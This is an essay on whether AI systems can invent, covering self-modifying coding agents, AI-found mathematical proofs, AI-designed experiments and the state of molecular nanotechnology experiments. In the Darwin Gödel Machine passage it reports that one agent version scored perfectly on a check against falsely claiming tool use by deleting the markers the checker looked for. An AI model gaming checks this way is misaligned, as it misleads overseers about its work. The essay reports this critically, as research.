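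The *Darwin Gödel Machine*, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues described in 2025, replaces the proof with a test. It starts with a simple coding agent, which consists of an LLM and a program that lets the LLM read and edit files and run commands. The agent edits that program to make a new version of itself, which attempts a set of coding tasks. Versions that still work go into an archive, and any of them can become the parent of a new version.

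After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of its test tasks on SWE-bench, a collection of real software faults, up from 20% at the start. Its score on Polyglot, another set of tasks, rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The LLM stayed the same, but the agent had given itself better editing tools and learned to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Some of the changes that led to the best agent had lowered its ancestors' scores, much like the harmful mutations in Avida. When the researchers discarded the archive and built only on the latest version, progress soon stalled.

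The same project also shows the danger of trusting a score. The researchers asked the system to stop its agents from falsely reporting that they had run a tool. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers that the checking program looked for.

In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) let the evaluator evolve as well. Their system, first released in June 2026, evolves coding agents alongside AI reviewers that grade the agents' work. One reviewer does the grading for a period while challengers evolve. A challenger then replaces it only if it does better on a set of code changes that people have already accepted or rejected. After a replacement, the system deletes every score that depended on the old reviewer, because scores from different reviewers aren't comparable.

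The researchers tested the system on DeepSWE, a harder set of software tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the LLM inside the agents, solved 68.8% of the held-out tasks when run with little reasoning effort and an ordinary agent program. A search with a fixed evaluator raised this to 75.0%, and the Red Queen version reached 82.1%. The gap between the two searches may amount to only two tasks, because all the evolved agents' scores are multiples of 1/28 and the test may have had as few as 28 tasks. The improvement over the original agent was larger, but it shrank at higher reasoning effort, where the evolved agent scored 85.7% and plain Astra 83.0%.

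Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, use one agent to rewrite code and a second to rewrite both agents' instructions. They used the agents to design optimizers, which are programs that search for the best settings of another system. The agents started from a deliberately naive starting point and ran for a hundred rounds. On three kinds of problem, the resulting optimizers outperformed the human-made ones the researchers tried.

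None of these systems has changed its own purpose. A Darwin Gödel Machine gets better at fixing software because its designers score it on that task, and it is not allowed to edit the scoring code. The Red Queen version can change its reviewers, but people's past decisions still determine which reviewer is selected.

### Ten thousand agents and a vortex

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence of unplanned invention because it has the best verifiers. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step, so a wrong proof has almost no way to pass as long as people have stated the theorem correctly. By contrast, an evolved arrangement of carbon atoms could succeed in a physicist's model only because the model has a bug.

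In September 2026 OpenAI solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. For about ninety years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. The proof shows that it can if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The flow is a vortex that spirals inward and stretches, spinning faster as it narrows. Several quantities in the equations become enormous but cancel almost exactly, so the outside force stays smooth.

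OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that staff gave different groups of AI agents different versions of the problem, some asking for a proof that blowup is impossible and others for a proof that it happens. They also set some easier problems, including the same question for the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, the internal friction of a fluid. Nearly a hundred agents solved the Euler problem in about 50 hours, without needing an outside force.

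The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the Euler solution. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches and used a coding tool to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents working at once and finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The Navier–Stokes work involved 2.7 million messages between agents and 130 billion tokens (word fragments) of output.

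No human wrote the proof or told the agents which answer was right. But Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's mathematicians directed the agents, and OpenAI's account supports this. People chose the problem, noticed that the Euler result made it promising, and decided where to focus.

People disagree about how much else humans contributed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for the AI company Anthropic, had already proved blowup for the Euler equations with a smooth outside force. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the approach they used. Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was using it, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). OpenAI began its effort on the day it heard rumors that somebody had solved Millennium problems,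 and Buckmaster believes the rumors were about his work with Alpöge. He had been putting drafts into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on them and says he got no answer.

OpenAI replies that neither its staff nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication, and that nobody looked up user data to solve the problem. It concedes it can't rule out that anonymized data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's, while Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said OpenAI's Euler proof used a totally different method.

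The dispute matters here because it is about prior knowledge. If the agents got the idea of using an outside force from people, through the published papers or in some other way, then the strategy was human. But they still had to find the vortex and make the cancellation work, which nobody had managed before. The Euler proof is better evidence of unplanned invention because it established blowup without any outside force, which Buckmaster and Alpöge's Euler result had not done.

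### A code from the aliens

On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results at once, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture concerns problems whose best solution is hard to find, such as dividing a network's points into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s always gets within about 12% of the best division. If the conjecture is true, no fast method can guarantee even a slightly better result, unless every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, which few experts believe.

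*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had herself worked towards a proof for many years. Arguments in this field depend on error-detecting codes, ways of writing information so that a test can catch mistakes by reading only a few symbols. Moshkovitz wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" with a recursive construction, unlike the codes researchers normally use. She called it "some alien craziness", and still suspects that a proof using a more natural code exists.

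In May 2026, Bubeck had been more modest about an earlier OpenAI result, which disproved another conjecture. He told Scientific American for *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Moshkovitz described the October proof in almost the opposite way, though she found it so badly written that she couldn't read it without help from an AI. According to Aaronson, it seemed that almost none of the new proofs had yet been understood by any human, although Lean had already checked some of them. The B-24's engineers could similarly test its wing but not explain it.

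Some of the other October results also surprised experts. One answered a question about quantum computers that Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg had posed in 2007, and the answer was the opposite of what most people expected. Another is a method for multiplying n-by-n grids of numbers in n^2.25 steps, using what Aaronson describes as a completely different approach from the previous record of about n^2.37. (AlphaEvolve's n^2.79 was a record only for methods built from 4-by-4 grids, not for very large grids.) OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* lists a construction of non-sofic groups, a type of mathematical object that nobody had known to exist. Producing such an object is close to inventing something, whereas many proofs only confirm what everyone believed.

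In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's LLM, Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how regularly the prime numbers are spread. *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He's Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude* (Dupré, 2026) reports that the proof took up more than 250,000 pages, with millions of lines of Lean code to check it. Three months earlier, Claude had tried the problem and failed, though it raised the share of the zeros known to obey the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%. *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (Anthropic, 2026) credits decades of earlier research for this increase and states that the company did not expect those techniques to lead to a full proof.

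Days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. The statement implies that the permanent, a quantity calculated from a grid of numbers, is much harder to compute than the determinant, although their formulas look nearly identical. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, explains that researchers had regarded the problem since the late 1970s as a warm-up for P versus NP, the most famous problem in computer science. The two proofs give different bounds on how hard the permanent is. Two successes so close together suggest that the result had become achievable, as with Whittle's and von Ohain's jet engines, in this case because the models had become good enough.

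### Experiments that surprised physicists

Some AI-designed experiments have worked in the physical world, which mathematical inventions don't have to do. In *AI Is Inventing Physics Experiments Humans Never Even Imagined*, Leong (2026) describes how the physicist Mario Krenn, stuck on a problem in quantum optics, left a program called Melvin searching overnight and came back to find a working design. Melvin tried different arrangements of lasers, mirrors, crystals and other components, and calculated what each would do to the light. The search was largely blind, but Melvin saved each useful arrangement as a new component that later searches could build on.

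One of Melvin's designs, which nobody had planned, was for creating a particular kind of entanglement (a quantum link) between three particles of light that can each be in more than two states. Physicists in Vienna built an experiment based on it and reported in 2018 that it worked.

Krenn later turned to gravitational-wave detectors, which bounce laser light along tunnels several kilometres long to measure tiny ripples in space. *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023) describes a search he carried out with Yehonathan Drori and Rana Adhikari. They began with a layout containing far more components than a detector needs and described each component by adjustable numbers. Setting a mirror's reflectivity to zero effectively removes it, so changing the numbers can change the layout. For each number, the program could calculate whether raising or lowering it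 would improve the detector.

The search found more than fifty designs that outperform the planned next generation of detectors under realistic limits on the equipment. The physicists also worked out why some of the strange layouts succeed. *Co-design of ground-based gravitational wave detector networks* (2026) adds reinforcement learning to this approach and searches for the best detectors within boundaries that people set.

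The detector designs are weaker evidence than the Vienna experiment, because their high scores come from a simulator and nobody is likely to build a kilometre-scale machine just to test them. The designs are more trustworthy than most simulated ones because the optics is very well understood. But all the parts were familiar, and a search that only combines known parts could not have invented the laser.

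### What people supplied

| Invention | Goal | Rules of the world | Prior knowledge | Verifier | Design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's antenna | Signal coverage, set by engineers | Simulated electromagnetism | Very little | Simulator, then real tests | Evolved |
| AlphaEvolve's 48 multiplications | Fewer multiplications, set by researchers | Arithmetic | LLM's training text | Exact calculation | Found by search |
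| Darwin Gödel Machine's agents | Coding tasks, set by researchers | A computer and a programming language | LLM's training text | Software tests | Simple human-written agent, then its own edits |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine's agents | Coding tasks, set by researchers | A computer and a programming language | LLM's training text | Software tests and evolved reviewers | Human-written starting agents, then their own edits |
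| Navier–Stokes proof | A published prize problem | Logic and the equations | Training text and stored web pages; extent disputed | Lean | Vortex from the agents; a similar strategy from people |
| Unique Games proof | A published conjecture | Logic | Earlier research | Lean | New code from the model |
| Melvin's experiment | A quantum state, chosen by physicists | Quantum optics | A list of components | Calculation, then a laboratory | Found by search |

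AI systems have already invented designs that no human planned, including the shape of the antenna, the vortex and the new code. But people chose every goal in the table and supplied the verifier or the data that the systems relied on.

The table probably understates the human contribution. OpenAI's agents worked from short problem statements, and Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis began when a staff member who is not a mathematician told it to "take a real stab" at it. *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) warns that such prompts can hide the expertise that went into choosing the problem, training the model and checking the answer. A model that has practised on thousands of problems written by mathematicians applies much of their skill to the next problem.

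### Could they have started from nothing?

The strongest version of this objection is that LLMs only extend what people have already built, whereas humanity started with no books. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes points out that people invented farming, science, computers and rockets without any outside intelligence assigning tasks and keeping the project on track. He argues that LLMs need humans to do this for them and always will, so they could not, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars a year in revenue without human intervention. He expects a different kind of AI, which learns more as the brain does, to do such things with far less computing power.

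Some of the evidence once offered for this view is out of date. AI systems have now settled many long-standing conjectures, which sceptics could once say no AI had done. These include the Riemann hypothesis, which Byrnes used as an example of a problem that stays unsolved despite a large prize. He mentioned it only as an analogy, in answer to people who say that a much better kind of AI, if it existed, would have been found already. He also suggested that a proof might turn out to be elegant once somebody found it. The proof that Alpöge and Claude found is more than 250,000 pages long, though a shorter one may exist.

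The mathematical results don't refute Byrnes's main claim, because proving a stated theorem isn't the same as running a company or founding a science. But he explicitly doesn't argue for that claim in the essay, and the results should make anyone less confident about what LLMs will never do. Thousands of agents worked together for several days to find the Navier–Stokes proof, and people redirected them a handful of times, which is less help than Byrnes's account suggests.

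The comparison with humanity is also unfair in one way, because no individual human starts from nothing either. Tsiolkovsky had Newton's laws and tables of chemical energies, and the Wrights had Lilienthal's aerodynamic tables. Someone raised without language or tools would be unlikely to invent a bicycle, let alone an aircraft. Humans invented things from scratch together, over some 300,000 years, and no AI system has had the chance to repeat that. A better test would be to train an LLM only on text from before a major discovery and see whether it could make the discovery. Whether AI can invent without human knowledge hardly matters in practice, since an AI that invents something dangerous or useful next year will have that knowledge to build on.

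### New words and new questions

In July 2026, Cao and Yang divided what is missing into two gaps. One, the *vocabulary gap*, is the difficulty of inventing new concepts instead of recombining old ones. They ask whether a model that had never seen any mathematics could look at five apples, seven chairs and three people and come up with the idea of number, and they think no current system could.

They give a definition that makes the claim testable. A new concept counts if, for some family of problems, it saves more than it adds and lets a search find some solution that the same amount of searching could not find before. Suppose a concept takes 50 lines to define and shortens each proof that uses it from 100 lines to 80. Using it in one proof raises the total from 100 lines to 130, but using it in ten lowers the total from 1,000 lines to 850.

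The code in the Unique Games proof, published three months later, looks like a counterexample to the claim that AI only recombines. It apparently meets the second condition, because people had searched for a proof for over twenty years without finding one. It will also meet the first, and count as a new concept by Cao and Yang's standard, if other proofs adopt it. If it is useful only for this theorem, it was an ingenious trick. *Large Language Models for Scientific Idea Generation* (Shahhosseini, Marioriyad and colleagues, 2025), a survey from the previous year, had found LLMs good at combining ideas and exploring a known field, but described creativity that changes the field itself as "still elusive". That was a fair summary at the time, but it would need more argument now.

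The *verifier gap* is more serious. It concerns ideas like entropy, whose value no test can yet show. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. Mathematicians had decided decades ago that most of these problems were worth solving. If an AI invented the next Unique Games Conjecture instead of proving the existing one, a proof checker could not show that the new conjecture was valuable.

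Evolving the evaluator only partly closes this gap. Iacob and colleagues also evolved AI systems to write scientific papers, which have no automatic test. A panel of AI reviewers accepted 40.5% of the resulting papers, compared with 21.8% for the baseline. The papers may be better, or they may just appeal more to AI reviewers. The researchers had to train the reviewers to be as strict with machine-written work as with human work, which shows how easily a paper's quality and its appeal to AI reviewers can differ.

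For a machine with a familiar purpose, such as a motor, the obstacle is how long testing takes, since testing a design in a laboratory is much slower than checking a proof in Lean.

### From the archive to the laboratory bench

The company Lila Sciences is trying to combine open-ended search with real experiments. It runs automated laboratories, which it calls AI Science Factories, that can test ideas from its AI systems. In 2025 it hired Kenneth Stanley, who helped create Picbreeder and novelty search, to build an open-endedness team. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) lists nine team members, including Joel Lehman, and describes projects on medicines made from messenger RNA and on quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics.

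Much of the team's work uses *quality-diversity* algorithms, which look for the best example in each of many categories. An ordinary search for restaurants in San Francisco would return the one with the highest rating, while a quality-diversity search would return the best one at each price in each neighborhood. In a laboratory, this approach should preserve odd materials that an ordinary search would discard. Thomas Sheppard, a member of the team, once worked for a maker of synthetic diamonds, where a batch that looked like rejects turned out to be what the project needed.

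The approach addresses a weakness in most of the systems above, which optimize only the score they were given. It also runs into novelty search's open-maze problem, because a material can be different but useless in endless ways. To address this, Lila uses LLMs to help judge which ideas are interesting, which brings human knowledge back in.

The company's profile describes plans and projects but no finished inventions, and its researchers disagree about how close they are. Sheppard sees "incremental or derivative creativity" in AI so far and thinks transformative work probably needs another breakthrough. Lehman is more hopeful because evolution was a "simple brainless algorithm" and still produced us. But evolution had billions of years and an enormous number of trials. An automated laboratory has neither, so it will have to depend on good guesses, as AI protein design already does, and on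 tests cheap enough to repeat.

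## What would it take for an AI to invent molecular nanotechnology?

People have published designs for molecular nanotechnology, which would build things from single atoms, since the 1980s. There are few easy ways to test these designs, and experimenters have only recently begun to carry out the simplest steps reliably. An AI that took up the problem today would start with a goal and many designs but very little data.

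### What Drexler proposed

In a 1981 paper, the American engineer Eric Drexler argued that since cells build machines out of proteins, people could learn to design their own proteins and use them to make better tools. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book for general readers, he predicted that this would lead to "assemblers", machines that could build almost any stable structure, including more assemblers, by holding reactive molecules in position.

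Drexler's *Nanosystems* (1992), which grew out of his doctoral thesis, worked out the physics. The machines it describes have stiff parts of diamond-like carbon and run in a vacuum, unlike anything in a cell. They build by *mechanosynthesis*, making chemical bonds by mechanically positioning reactive molecules. Drexler calculated that one device could do more than a million such operations a second, and that many devices together could make a one-kilogram object in under three hours.

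He chose diamond for its stiffness, because heat shakes every part of a machine this small. A part typically strays from its place by √(kT/s), where kT is the thermal energy (about 4 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature) and s is the stiffness of its support. With a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre, the part strays by 0.02 nanometres, a small fraction of the 0.15 nanometres between two bonded carbon atoms. If the support were a hundred times less stiff, the part would stray by 0.2 nanometres and often react with the wrong atom.

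The right reaction also has to be favored over the wrong ones. If a wrong outcome takes an extra energy Δ, heat will produce it in roughly e^(−Δ/kT) of cases. Breaking a typical chemical bond takes a few electronvolts (eV). A margin of 0.9 eV gives less than one error in 10^15 operations at room temperature, which is about the error rate Drexler designed for.

Nobody has built such a machine, but others have added detail to the plans. In 2008 Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle described a set of nine molecular tools for building diamond, with 65 reaction sequences checked by calculation. This work is probably in every LLM's training data, so we can no longer use molecular nanotechnology to test whether an AI would come up with the idea by itself. An AI that made it work would still deserve credit for the many steps that the plans leave out.

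### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

Drexler's best-known critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering buckyballs, hollow cages of sixty carbon atoms. In *Scientific American* in 2001, he pointed out that a chemical reaction involves a dozen or so atoms around the ones that bond, and argued that an assembler would need a finger to control each of them. He said the fingers would be too fat to fit, because they would be made of atoms too. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonds to a finger may not detach in the right place.

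Drexler replied that he had never proposed fingers. His machines would bring one reactive molecule up to another, and the two would then react through ordinary chemistry, much as molecules do when an enzyme holds them together. In their 2003 debate in *Chemical & Engineering News*, Smalley answered that anything resembling an enzyme would need water, and so could not make materials such as steel or silicon crystals. He also insisted that mechanical motion alone can't make two molecules react as intended.

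Neither could prove his case from theory. In 2006, a US National Research Council committee concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates or speeds of such manufacturing, and that experiments would have to settle the question.

### A microscope turned upside down

The most relevant experiments come from CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company funded by the Canadian government and a banknote-printing company. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors on its papers.

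The company works with a scanning tunnelling microscope, which normally holds a sharp metal tip just above a surface. An electric current flows across the gap and changes steeply with distance, so the microscope can map single atoms. Researchers have used such tips to push atoms since about 1990. Making strong bonds is harder, mainly because nobody knows which atoms are at the end of the tip. Alonso Perez, Blunt and colleagues (2026) review two decades of such work at the University of Nottingham in *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber*. They explain that microscopists often fix a bad tip by jabbing it into the surface and seeing whether the images improve. One of their tips looked badly deformed under an electron microscope, yet it had moved cesium atoms with perfect precision.

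Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues (2025), in *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, avoid this problem by swapping the roles of tip and surface. Their probe ends in a flat terrace of silicon atoms, tens of nanometres across. On the surface below stand scattered molecules, each with three legs, a rigid cage for a body, and a head made of two carbon atoms capped with iodine. These molecules are sharper than the probe, so when the probe passes over one, the resulting image shows the end of the *probe*. The same molecule can then work as a tool:

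1. The operator picks a molecule that gives a clear image and raises the voltage until the iodine comes off. This leaves a very reactive carbon atom on top.
2. Using the image, the operator lines this carbon up with a chosen atom on the probe and sets the voltage to zero.
3. The probe moves towards the molecule by 0.2 nanometres and back. If a new image shows no change, the operator tries again, going 0.05 nanometres deeper each time.
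4. Once something has changed, the operator moves the probe over a fresh molecule to see the result.

In the first test, the carbon had to pull a single hydrogen atom off the probe, and it did so in 27 of 28 trials. According to the calculations, moving the hydrogen to the carbon lowers the energy by about 2 eV, but at a distance an energy barrier of about 1.2 eV keeps the atom on the probe. Pushing the molecule and the probe together is enough to transfer the atom because the barrier falls to zero as they approach each other.

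This is strong evidence against Smalley's claim about mechanical motion. The reaction happened because the machine brought two reactants close enough together, without water or voltage. Smalley's point about sticky fingers has held up better. The hydrogen stays on the tool, so each tool molecule works only once, and CBN needs a fresh one for every step. That is fine on a surface with thousands of them, but a factory would need tools it could reload.

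The idea for the tool also dated back to at least 1991, when Charles Musgrave, Merkle and two colleagues calculated that this kind of two-carbon head would pull hydrogen off a diamond surface.

### Eighteen atoms

Building also requires adding atoms. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (Cowie, Deimert and colleagues, May 2026) reports that the same tool can deposit its two carbon atoms on the probe's silicon. The team covered the silicon with hydrogen, which makes it unreactive, and then removed two hydrogen atoms to leave a reactive spot. The tool's carbon bonded to the silicon there. When the probe pulled back, the bond between the carbon and the tool broke, and the carbon pair settled into place.

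The team repeated this nine times to draw an X of eighteen carbon atoms at 4 degrees above absolute zero, where the carbon pairs stayed put for days to weeks. The team also put carbon on top of carbon, a first step toward building in three dimensions. This produced a four-carbon chain that nobody had reported before. The largest structure made this way has two of these chains side by side.

| Step | Successes | Rate |
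|---|---|---|
| Placing one carbon pair | 184 of 197 | 93% |
| Placing a second pair beside it | 71 of 73 | 97% |
| Extending one pair to a four-carbon chain | 45 of 49 | 92% |
| Extending the other pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% |

Multiplying the four rates gives about a 70% chance of completing the sequence without a mistake. These figures are impressive for chemistry on single atoms, but the chance of completing a sequence falls quickly as it gets longer. If each step works 93% of the time, the chance that a hundred steps all work is 0.93^100, which is about 0.07%, or one in 1,400.

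| Steps in a row | Chance of no error at 93% a step | Rate needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (the X) | 52% | 92.6% |
| 100 | 0.07% | 99.3% |
| 1,750 | about 10^-55 | 99.96% |

The last row shows how many steps it would take to place about 3,500 atoms in pairs. A planetary gear that Drexler and Merkle designed, a single component of a machine, has about that many atoms.

Correcting errors would help much more than better tools. If the team could notice and undo every mistake, a hundred successful steps would take only about 108 attempts. Cells also rely on error correction. The enzyme that copies DNA inserts a wrong letter roughly once in 100,000 letters, and proofreading and repair then reduce the rate to about one in ten billion.

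Some of CBN's mistakes look fixable. Across the four kinds of step, 24 of 351 attempts failed. In nine of those failures, the tool pulled off a nearby hydrogen atom instead of leaving its carbon. Alonso Perez and colleagues note that in 2017 two other groups, using a different kind of microscope, put single hydrogen atoms back onto silicon. If CBN could reverse those nine failures, the chance of completing a hundred steps would rise from about 0.08% to about 1%. Most of the other failures had no identifiable cause, so nobody knows yet how to prevent them.

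Correction also depends on seeing the mistake, and images of atoms can mislead. In 2013 and 2014, several groups, including the one at Nottingham, published microscope images with fine lines between molecules where they expected weak bonds called hydrogen bonds. Other researchers then found equally clear lines between atoms that had no bond. The flexible molecule at the end of the microscope's tip had produced the lines by bending as it passed. Cowie and colleagues guard against this by comparing each image with a simulated one and by checking how the tool's own images change. These checks work well for structures they expect but are less reliable for unexpected ones.

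### A tool redesigned from bond energies

A month later, the company published a small but clear example of planned invention. In *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026) used the same tool on bare silicon, without the hydrogen covering. The tool left carbon on the surface in 107 of 197 tries, or 54%. (The May paper also has a total of 197, by coincidence.) In many of the other tries, it pulled out a silicon atom instead. At this success rate, the team could seldom make more than about five planned changes in a row.

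Once the tool's carbon has bonded to a silicon atom, the retreating probe stretches a chain of bonds, and the outcome depends on which one breaks. According to the team's calculations, it takes 5.21 eV to break the bond between the carbon and the germanium atom in the tool's cage, and 5.18 eV to break the one between the carbon and the silicon. The 0.03 eV difference is too small to predict which of the two will break first. The three bonds that hold the silicon atom in the surface take only 2.2 to 2.6 eV each, and if they break one after another, the silicon atom comes away.

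The team wanted a tool that *always* removed silicon. They reasoned that the carbon could not stay behind if the cage held it more tightly, so they replaced the germanium atom with a carbon atom. The energy of the cage's bond to the carbon rose to 5.49 eV. They also shortened the legs so that the molecule could stand on the surface in fewer ways. The new tool removed silicon in all 63 tries at 4 K (degrees above absolute zero) and all 100 at 77 K, a temperature that cheap liquid nitrogen can maintain.

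A blind search would have required making and testing many molecules, and new molecules of this sort are slow to make. The team instead used bond energies to choose the right atom. However, the experiment changed the legs and the atom together. The researchers attribute the result to the atom, and the bond energies support this explanation, but the team did not report testing the two changes separately.

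Even after 163 tries without a failure, the true failure rate could be as high as 1.8%, since that record wouldn't be very surprising at that rate. A hundred steps would then all succeed only 16% of the time. The longest pattern the team shows took about ten removals. While making these patterns, the team also corrected an error for the first time. One removal dislodged a second silicon atom, leaving it loose on the surface, and the team picked it up with another tool.

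People did this reasoning. Blue and colleagues mention using AI only for mock peer reviews of their draft, which they requested from Microsoft's Copilot. But current LLMs are good at tasks like comparing bond energies and proposing a substitution. An LLM would have had more trouble getting the measurements, because the company treats its data as intellectual property and does not publish all of it.

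### What AI does at the microscope

AI systems have made more progress with moving individual molecules into place. In *Automated Construction of Artificial Lattice Structures with Designer Electronic States* (2025), Narasimha, Telychko and colleagues used reinforcement learning to drag carbon monoxide molecules across a copper surface. These molecules bind only weakly to copper, so moving them is much easier than mechanosynthesis.

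The system had to choose the voltage, the current and the speed of the tip. The researchers, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, first tried settings at random. Few of these trials worked, so they added more from a narrower range that they knew from experience was promising. The program learned from these records before it took over the microscope. It then earned up to 10 points for moving a molecule closer to its target and 100 for getting it within 0.3 nanometres of the target. As it practised, its rewards rose and it needed fewer moves for each molecule.

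The system's main achievement was a pattern of 37 molecules that makes the electrons in the copper behave as they do in graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* (2026) reports that this took about 900 moves over 25 hours, or about 40 minutes per molecule. Drexler's devices would work about a hundred million times faster, and they would form chemical bonds rather than only move molecules.

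AZoNano also reports that the system worked for those 25 hours "without a human operator", but adds that somebody must occasionally repair the tip. The second statement fits the paper better. Sometimes the molecules began moving backwards, probably because the tip had changed, and a person had to step in. The AI also needed more training with each new tip. It learned to move the molecules but invented nothing, since people chose the pattern and wrote the rules for planning each molecule's path along the rows of copper atoms.

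Other systems do other parts of a microscopist's job. Another Oak Ridge program steers a microscope to the most informative parts of a sample, according to AZoM's *Transforming Atomic Force Microscopy With Autonomous AI Driven Imaging Tools* (2026). Alonso Perez and colleagues describe a program that learned to pull molecules out of a layer one at a time. They also note that in 2011 the Nottingham group used a genetic algorithm, a kind of evolutionary algorithm, to improve a microscope tip. The algorithm avoided the reality gap because it worked on the real tip rather than a simulated one.

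Philip Moriarty's group now asks whether an AI could learn to select the right tip for each kind of atomic operation and to correct its errors, and they link this to the "nanofactory" that Drexler imagined. The question is notable because Moriarty has argued with Drexler's supporters about these ideas since the early 2000s, and in 2008 he won public funding to test them. In their review, the group is cautious for now. Placing single copper atoms one after another is still the exception in their own work, because the tip often drops a cluster. One deposit succeeded only when the tip came down slightly to one side of the atom already there.

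An AI that did for mechanosynthesis what Oak Ridge's system does for carbon monoxide would be very useful. CBN's method suits automation because every step follows the same routine of aligning, pushing and checking, and the flat silicon probe changes less than a metal tip. But such an AI would only make the existing tools work faster. To invent something, it would also have to choose which new molecule to make, as CBN's chemists did, and none of these systems does that.

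### The route through proteins and DNA

Work on Drexler's original suggestion of starting with proteins has gone much further. Biochemists don't have to put each atom in place, because a protein chain folds by itself and a cell or a test tube can make billions of copies at once. Each trial therefore takes little enough effort for blind search to be practical.

Frances Arnold, a chemical engineer at Caltech, shared a Nobel Prize in 2018 for her work on *directed evolution*, in which researchers make random changes to a gene, let bacteria produce the altered proteins, test them and put the best through another round. In 1993 she used it to adapt a protein-cutting enzyme to a solvent in which it normally barely works. After several rounds, the enzyme had ten changes to its chain and was 256 times as active in the solvent as the original. The changes were random, but Arnold chose the goal, the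 starting point and the test. Directed evolution is a better model of useful evolution than most of the simulated worlds, because physics supplies the rules and researchers don't have to write them.

In 2016 her group evolved an enzyme that joins carbon to silicon, which no known living thing does. They started with a protein from a hot-spring bacterium that happened to do this very weakly. Three changes to the protein made it about fifteen times as effective as the best catalysts chemists had designed. CBN makes the same kind of bond one at a time in a vacuum near absolute zero, while Arnold's enzyme makes enormous numbers of them in water. But the enzyme forms these bonds only within small molecules that drift freely, and can't put one at a chosen spot on a crystal.

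AI can now improve guesses about which proteins will work before anyone tests them, as the bond energies did for CBN's tool. In *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its general-purpose models had designed new proteins meant to attach to particular targets. Specialized biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets, whereas Keefe and Szostak found that about one random protein in 10^11 binds ATP. The rate for the designed proteins is around ten billion times higher, although the two figures aren't strictly comparable because the targets and tests were different.

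A protein that sticks to its target is still far from being a machine. The machine in the earlier example needs five new proteins, which random sampling would find about once in 10^55 tries. If each design has an 11% chance of working, all five will work together about once in 62,000 tries, provided they don't interfere with one another. A laboratory can test tens of thousands of proteins, and if it tests the five parts separately, each will take about nine tries.

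People have already designed simple rotary machines this way. In 2022 a group in Munich built a motor by folding long strands of DNA into shape and drove its arm round with an alternating electric field. The same year, David Baker's laboratory in Seattle designed protein rings that sit around protein axles, though the parts jiggled between positions rather than turning steadily in one direction.

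| | Scanning probe | Proteins and DNA |
|---|---|---|
| How parts reach their places | An operator or program moves each one | They fold and stick together by themselves |
| Copies made at once | One | Billions or more |
| Usual conditions | Vacuum, 4 to 77 K | Water, near room temperature |
| Product | A few stiffly bonded atoms | Soft machines with up to hundreds of thousands of atoms |
| What limits it | Errors and speed | Softness, and the need for parts that assemble themselves |

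The microscope makes the right kind of bond but is far too slow to produce material in bulk. Biology can do that, but the material is the wrong kind. Drexler hoped that protein machines would build stiffer machines, which would then build even stiffer ones, but nobody has demonstrated the first step.

### How much experiment would an AI need?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone, think it could develop molecular nanotechnology quickly. They point out that a blade of grass is a solar-powered factory that copies itself, and that evolution made it by blind search out of proteins, whose folds are held together by forces far weaker than the bonds in diamond. They think it would be very odd if physics allowed nothing better. An AI could also think thousands of times faster than people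 and would waste fewer experiments, they argue, so decades of human research are a poor guide to how long an AI would take.

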